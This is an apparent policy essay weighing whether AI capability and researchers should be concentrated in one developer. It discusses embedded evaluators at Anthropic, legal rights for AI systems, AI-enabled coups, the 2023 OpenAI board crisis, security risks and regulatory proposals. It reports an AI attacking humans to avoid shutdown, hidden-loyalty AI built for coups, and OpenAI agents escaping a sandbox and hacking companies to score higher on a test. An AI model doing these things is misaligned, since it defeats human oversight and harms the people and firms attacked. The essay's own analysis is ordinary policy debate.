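Faster progress also makes secrets more valuable. Buck and Anders guessed that inside access was worth 2.5 months of progress, which at twice the old pace equals what used to take five. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep out information "that could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish defended this as refusing to hand others a roadmap. Employees who know the withheld information can still change jobs, while outsiders have to take METR's reasoning largely on trust.

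Keeping models unreleased is another form of withholding. Anthropic's researchers have been working with three models that the company finished training between July and October, while customers use weaker ones. A rival that hired one of these researchers would not get the internal model that had made them so productive.

METR saw no major obstacle to further acceleration over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggests that a naive extrapolation puts fully automated research less than a year away. A developer's most important researchers might then be AI systems that it owns and can copy, retrain or switch off.

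### Letting AI systems own property and make contracts

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that complete control of this kind could be dangerous for people. They consider future systems that can carry out long-term plans and whose goals partly conflict with ours. Because the law treats AI systems as property, such a system would have nothing to lose by resisting. Its owners, knowing this, would have reason to disable it first.

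Salib and Goldstein model the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace to a fight. For humans, attacking means shutting the system down or permanently changing its goals. For the AI, it means permanently taking power from humans. The following invented figures have the same structure:

| | AI leaves humans alone | AI attacks |
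|---|---|---|
| **Humans leave AI alone** | 5 for each side | Humans 0, AI 8 |
| **Humans attack** | Humans 8, AI 0 | 2 for each side |

If the AI expects humans to leave it alone, it gets 8 by attacking and 5 by holding back. If it expects an attack, it gets 2 by attacking and 0 by holding back. Humans face the same payoffs, so both sides attack and get 2 each, although each would get 5 if both held back.

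The proposed remedy is to give AI systems the basic economic rights that companies have to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. Suppose trade then brings each side another 1 for every year of peace. After ten years, peace is worth 15 to each, nearly twice as much as a successful attack. The two sides can start with small exchanges, so that neither risks much at once and a side that cheats loses all later exchanges.

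The rights depend on one another. A promise to pay an AI for its work means little if a court won't enforce it or if the owner can take the payment back. Salib and Goldstein doubt that a ban on cruelty to AI systems, like those that protect some animals, would help much, because it would give neither side anything to gain from continued cooperation. Their argument concerns human safety and does not require AI systems to be conscious.

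Trade makes peace possible in this game but does not guarantee it. A side that expects to be attacked still does best by attacking, because it gets 2 instead of 0. For peace to last, the AI has to believe that people will keep respecting its rights, even after an election or a frightening accident, and people have to believe that the AI is not just waiting for a better moment to attack.

The size of the gains from trade is a more serious problem. In the example, trade has to last more than three years before peace is worth more than attacking. A system that expected to outgrow any need for people sooner than that would still attack. One reply is comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is better at everything gains by leaving some tasks to others, because their own time is limited. But an AI that can copy itself has much less reason to save time. Once another copy costs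 less to run than a person costs to feed and house, people may have little left to sell.

Property rights could also make a hostile system stronger. An AI that works around the clock could earn money quickly, then buy chips and pay people to act for it. Limiting what it may own would reduce this danger but also weaken its reason to cooperate. The law would also have to decide who the owner is. If a thousand copies do a job together and the developer then retrains the model, it is unclear which copy holds the contract or whether the retrained model must honour it.

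Developers also have a commercial reason to object. A company that spends billions training a research system expects to own the system's work. If the system could make its own contracts, it might accept a better offer from a rival, as any of the six researchers could, and might be able to work for both companies at once.

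## Risks of gathering capability in one developer

The calculation for the six researchers used an invented figure of 20 million for the harm of concentration. Nobody has measured this harm, because no developer has ever held most of the world's AI capability. The evidence consists of scenarios of how something could go wrong and a few episodes at companies that still had strong rivals. Scenarios can show which conditions a danger depends on, but not how likely it is.

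Even tiny changes in the probability of a disaster can affect whether hiring the six is worthwhile. Suppose a disaster would cost 1 trillion. If hiring them made it more likely by one in 50,000, the expected harm would be 20 million, and hiring them would break even if there were a 30% chance that they would otherwise join the foreign firm, as before. At one in 10,000, the expected harm would be 100 million and the break-even chance 70%. If the developer were so careful that hiring them made a disaster less likely by one in 50,000, the break-even chance would fall to 10%. Nobody can estimate such small changes, so people mostly argue about whether concentration raises or lowers the risk.

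### Taking power without followers

People who try to seize a government usually need the cooperation of soldiers, officials and technicians. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow failed partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this safeguard by doing the work of people who might refuse. Suppose a plot needs 20 people to obey, and each has an independent 90% chance of obeying. The chance that all 20 obey is about 12%. If AI systems that always obey replace 18 of them, the chance rises to 81%.

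Davidson and his co-authors describe several ways to use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to one person. The leaders of an AI company could train systems to be secretly loyal to them. Those systems could pass an army's tests and later act for the company's leaders. A few people with exclusive access to systems far better than any human at hacking, strategy or weapons design could use them to gain power step by step.

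Recruitment most directly affects the risk that one group has exclusive access to the strongest AI systems. If several developers have similar systems, the target of a cyberattack can use one to find the weaknesses that another would exploit, but nobody has a comparable defence against a developer that is a year ahead because it hired so many of the best people. Access can be just as narrow inside a company, for example if only three executives can use a version of the model without safeguards or logs. The report therefore recommends training systems to refuse to help with a coup, auditing them for hidden loyalties, sharing the strongest ones with several institutions and having governments buy from more than one supplier.

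A reader replied on LessWrong that a human who attempted such a coup would also make it easier for AI systems to take power for themselves, because the plotter would have to trust the systems and could not easily use other people to control them.

The coup scenario assumes AI that can replace most of the people a government relies on, which does not exist yet. The scenario is more useful for identifying which safeguards would matter than for estimating how likely a coup is.

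Supporters of concentration can reply that with ten developers, there are ten sets of executives who might attempt this and ten sets of training runs to check for hidden loyalties. METR has six people working inside Anthropic, so the same coverage of ten developers would take 60, and few people have the skills. But if the inspectors miss something at the only developer, no rival would be able to respond.

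A dispute with the US military also supports arguments both for and against gathering capability in one developer. Anthropic would not let the military use its models to spy on Americans en masse or to run weapons without human control, and the Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, nearly 1,000 Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to resist the same pressure, while both companies were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. When there are several developers, a government refused by one can try another. A sole developer's refusal would be harder to get around, but if it agreed, there would be no other developer to refuse.

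### How OpenAI's staff defeated its board

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board controlled the company through a nonprofit and owed its first duty to the mission rather than to investors. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire Altman and Greg Brockman to lead a new research team, and OpenAI's staff said Microsoft had promised jobs to all of them too. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned. These employees included Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted for the dismissal. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

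The OpenAI staff's threat to move to Microsoft was credible because Microsoft had the computing power and a licence to OpenAI's technology, so they could have carried on with much the same work. California law also helped, because it voids most non-compete agreements. A year of garden leave, which DeepMind can impose in London, would have made the threat much weaker.

The OpenAI employees who threatened to leave after the board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 are a single case, and their motives were mixed. They were expecting to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, and the board had told them little about its reasons. A law firm's later review found that worries about product safety had not prompted the dismissal. The episode is therefore weak evidence about whether staff prefer profit to caution. It is much stronger evidence that a board's legal powers give it little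 control when another company will hire all the staff.

If OpenAI had been the only serious developer, its staff would have had nowhere else to go, and the board would probably have won. But staff at a sole developer would be just as powerless against a chief executive who abused the company's position. Employees' power also depends on the company needing them. Claude reportedly accounted for more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. People still direct that work, but a company whose AI systems did nearly all of its research could lose 700 employees and keep operating.

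### One target for thieves

Gathering people, model weights and methods in one developer can make them easier to protect, but it also lets a single breach expose all of them. If five developers each hold a different fifth of the important secrets, and each has an independent 10% chance of losing them in a given year, thieves get an average of 10% of the secrets per year, and the chance that they get everything in the same year is 1 in 100,000. If one developer holds all the secrets and halves the risk by spending more on security, the average loss falls to 5%, but the chance of losing everything rises to 5%. If the bigger prize then attracts enough attackers to push the risk back to 10%, the average loss also returns to 10%.

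The case for a single site is stronger if the five developers hold much the same secrets, because a thief then needs to steal from only one of them. The chance that at least one fails to protect its secrets is 41%. Buck and Anders doubt that the companies have many important algorithmic secrets, which suggests that the companies' methods overlap.

Existing security gives little reason to trust a single developer to protect its models from theft. Rob Wiblin, host of a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that it seems entirely possible that China's government is stealing model weights from American companies. If so, it has more extensive access to frontier models than the US government has.

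Security failures can also start inside a developer. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents escaped a locked testing environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Gathering capability in one developer would leave fewer such environments to secure, but a fault in that developer's environment could release the most capable systems.

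### Experts who miss the same things

Suppose a testing method cannot detect 10% of a model's dangerous flaws, however many people use it, and each expert independently finds 70% of the rest. Ten experts using it will together miss about 10% of the flaws. If five of them switch to a second method that cannot detect an unrelated 10%, the ten will together miss only about 1%.

Researchers at one developer are more likely to share methods and blind spots, because their employer chooses their tools and decides which risks matter. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the independent AI Now Institute, argues in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that Anthropic's safety policies have always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on present harm, such as ordinary chatbot errors. People have already used Claude in fraud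 schemes and to steal Mexican government data. An employee could make the same criticism, but a company worried about catastrophes tends to hire people who share that worry.

Outsiders can also read the same evidence differently. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If METR's staff had worked for Anthropic, the public might never have learned of the disagreement.

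The case for a single employer is that its experts can study every accident and internal model together, while experts at competing companies often cannot. Having several employers also doesn't guarantee different points of view. Reviewers for Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) note that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military applications and gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026.

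Still, the reviewers could compare these companies. They moved Meta from sixth place to fourth and xAI from fourth to seventh, and gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Such grades depend on the reviewers' judgement, but a sole developer could not look bad by comparison because it would have no competitors.

### Whether a leader would use its time

The best argument for concentration comes from the racing models, in which a developer with a large lead can be careful without being overtaken. This argument depends on the leader choosing to use its lead for safety.

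Anthropic has given some evidence that it would delay training for the sake of safety. It postponed the first stage of training for its next advanced model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and the protection of its weights. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, ruled out a security incident as the cause. OpenAI also paused model training after the Hugging Face breach, although it had close competitors. Both delays were short and self-reported, and both companies could continue other research in the meantime.

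In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally if its safety measures were inadequate. It reasoned that the world could become less safe if one developer stopped while less careful ones continued. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reads the new policy as a commitment to safety only when Anthropic is in the lead, and one that the company could change again. On this reading, concentrating capability in Anthropic would make it more careful, as the racing models predict, but the public would be relying on a promise that the company has already changed once.

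A leading developer may also never feel far enough ahead to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause partly to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first. A company that had absorbed every American rival would still have that reason to hurry. Amodei also accepts that a company at the front speeds up the whole field, though it has more influence on others.

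### Where safety researchers should work

AI safety researchers face a choice about whether to join a frontier developer. The developer can offer them access to unreleased models, large amounts of computing power and a chance to influence its decisions. In return, it gets their skills and some credibility from their reputation.

Amodei argues for joining, on the grounds that responsible practices attract the best people and competitors then copy the practices to attract such people themselves. He calls this the "Race to the Top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few recruits have done so, he writes, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

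His evidence is his own experience of recruiting, and his company benefits if people believe him. The mechanism is plausible, but it works only if several developers are competing for the same people. A developer that had already absorbed most of them would have few left to win over, so the best argument for absorbing people would gradually weaken as the developer absorbed more of them.

Critics reply that safety-minded researchers sped up AI by helping OpenAI scale up its early language models and then founding a competitor, and that their safety work could not make up for this. Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, accuses Anthropic's leaders of warning about self-improving AI in public while boasting to investors that it gives them an advantage. The researchers' effect on the pace of AI is hard to establish, because other companies might have built similar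 models a little later.

The disagreement also divides Anthropic's researchers. Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, claiming that the leading companies were "gambling with our lives", according to LBC's *Tech giants pledge action after AI chief urges slowdown* (2026). Anthropic safety researcher Evan Hubinger supported Coxon's warning and put the risk at more than 10% within a decade. He also said that Anthropic was trying to act responsibly but did not yet have a plan for keeping a superintelligent system aligned with human interests. Their estimates of the danger are similar, so the choice to stay or leave depends on how much each thinks an insider can change.

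OpenAI provides a discouraging example. In 2023 it promised a team working on the control of superintelligent AI a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had taken second place to products, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike soon joined Anthropic to do similar work. He had failed to change OpenAI's priorities, but he could take his skills to a competitor. He could not have done so if OpenAI had been the only developer.

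A researcher also has to consider who would do the job otherwise. Suppose a researcher would reduce risk by 3 units at a developer or by 2 units at an independent group. If the developer's next candidate would reduce risk by 2 units and the group has nobody else to hire, joining the developer adds only 1 unit of risk reduction, while staying independent adds 2. If the developer would otherwise leave the post empty, joining it adds 3 units and is the better choice.

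Figures on where safety researchers work are patchy, partly because companies move staff between safety and other projects. InfoCom reports that dozens of Anthropic's technical staff have moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 others will follow. That second group is over 16 times the size of METR's team inside the company. These transfers widen the gap between what a developer knows about its models and what anyone else can check, although they do not take researchers from independent groups, because the staff already worked at Anthropic.

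Whether a researcher should join a leading developer probably depends on their work. Someone who needs unreleased models, or wants to change how the developer trains them, has a good reason to join. Evaluators and critics are harder to replace outside the developer, and much of their value comes from being free to disagree in public.

### The public statements of 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. SiliconANGLE counted 1,134 signatories (*AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026), and Willison gives a later total of 1,324.

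OpenAI's staff fought their board in 2023, but this time company leaders supported the employees' open letter. Amodei signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, quotes a statement in which OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to the work. Signing a letter that the boss has also signed takes little courage, so the number of signatures doesn't show how many employees would oppose their company. Amodei called for a slowdown less than seven weeks later, but the Hugging Face breach could explain that just as well as the letter.

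The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, issued the second statement on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. It accused Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI first, despite the company's own warnings that people could lose control of such systems or use them to gather power. It concluded that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company", according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026).

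The statement's signatories disagree about much else. They include the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI to advance faster. Some, such as xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin, have commercial ties to the industry. As Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) points out, the statement accuses Anthropic over its conduct and is not a technical test of its models. It therefore adds no new evidence about how dangerous Claude is.

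It is still criticism that would be hard to make from inside, because an employee who signed would have been attacking their own company just before its stock market debut. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, signed a month after Anthropic said it was in early discussions with Hugging Face about evaluating its models. Investors were apparently not deterred, since the offering valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion.

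### Assessors who work inside but report outside

Embedded assessors can gain an insider's knowledge of a developer without being hired by it. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that they need expertise and independence, which means holding no equity in the company they evaluate. It compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks.

METR's six people have Anthropic office space and hardware, and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or, generally, the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly object to these without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators get less. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*,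 those in the lowest of three tiers, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish.

The limits on evaluators partly reflect the problem of tacit knowledge. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. METR's team cannot share what it learns, even with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

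*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. The bank comparison is weakest on this point, because a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners. A regulator that selected the assessors and paid them from a levy on developers would answer much of the objection, though it could not quickly train more assessors.

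METR's reports of November 2026 give some idea of what publication rights can achieve. They came from an earlier arrangement, which, according to ETV Bharat, Anthropic's McCandlish described as separate from the embedded evaluators. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also published its disagreement about the warning threshold. But because of the redactions, readers had to take much of its reasoning on trust.

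### Protecting staff and sharing research

Employees see things that assessors don't think to ask about, but some have signed agreements not to discuss them. In 2024 OpenAI dropped exit terms under which former staff risked losing shares if they criticised the company. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, published on the Effective Altruism Forum, relays former employees' claims that Anthropic also hid non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements and backed down only after the criticism of OpenAI. Anthropic said in 2024 that it would not enforce such clauses against people who raised safety concerns.

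A ban on these clauses would place little burden on developers and would not require anyone to change jobs. California already protects some AI employees who report catastrophic risks, and Wiblin sees signs that large majorities in Congress might support whistleblower protections. Such laws help more with known wrongdoing than with honest disagreements about risk, and they cannot make a company act on a warning.

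Developers can also share safety research without sharing staff. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models and published the results, and Elon Musk has suggested that AI companies review one another's models. Such testing counters shared blind spots because each company's testers bring their own methods. It also doesn't require companies to agree on the pace of development, which might need an antitrust exemption. But a company has little reason to let a competitor examine its best unreleased model, where early warning would be most useful.

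### Amodei's proposals and the charge of capture

On 30 November 2026 Amodei proposed five elements for a federal law on frontier AI. Developers would have to assess the risks of training models and using them internally, as well as the risks of releasing them. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and evaluators would work inside the companies. Developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successors. The government could also block training or deployment if a model's capabilities passed certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

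The plan would leave researchers with their current employers. Developers would lose less by being careful, because their rivals would have to wait too. The waiting period would also give people time to examine a system before it changed the next one.

David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, had attacked Amodei's first plan in September. In a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI have a "duopoly" at the frontier and could slow down without anyone's permission. He described METR as intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff. He also said that if the two companies demanded their preferred rules before slowing down, it would suggest they were seeking regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to suit themselves.

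Sacks has a point about the two leaders, since a slowdown by both would matter more than a slowdown by one. But he also told them to agree not to build superintelligence, and competition law makes such an agreement risky.

Whether the rules would protect the leading developers depends on the details. An assessment that costs 50 million takes 0.1% of a 50 billion budget but 10% of a 500 million one, so it would burden small developers most unless the law exempted them. The waiting period would most hinder companies whose models already do much of their research, including Anthropic.

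Others object that such plans are too weak. Brennan, Kak and Myers West warned in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* (2025) that an industry-written federal standard could block stricter state laws. They cited Washington state, where Microsoft supported a facial recognition law with optional audits while many advocates wanted to ban police use. Amodei's November plan partly addresses this concern, because it would let states pass stricter rules and keep companies liable for harm even if they complied. However, the Center for AI Safety alleges that Anthropic has tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York while publicly supporting oversight.

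Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Anthropic plans to test its own 14-day waiting period. The gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days is consistent with Amodei's argument that a company can do only so much alone, and equally with his critics' view that Anthropic will slow down properly only when its rivals have to.
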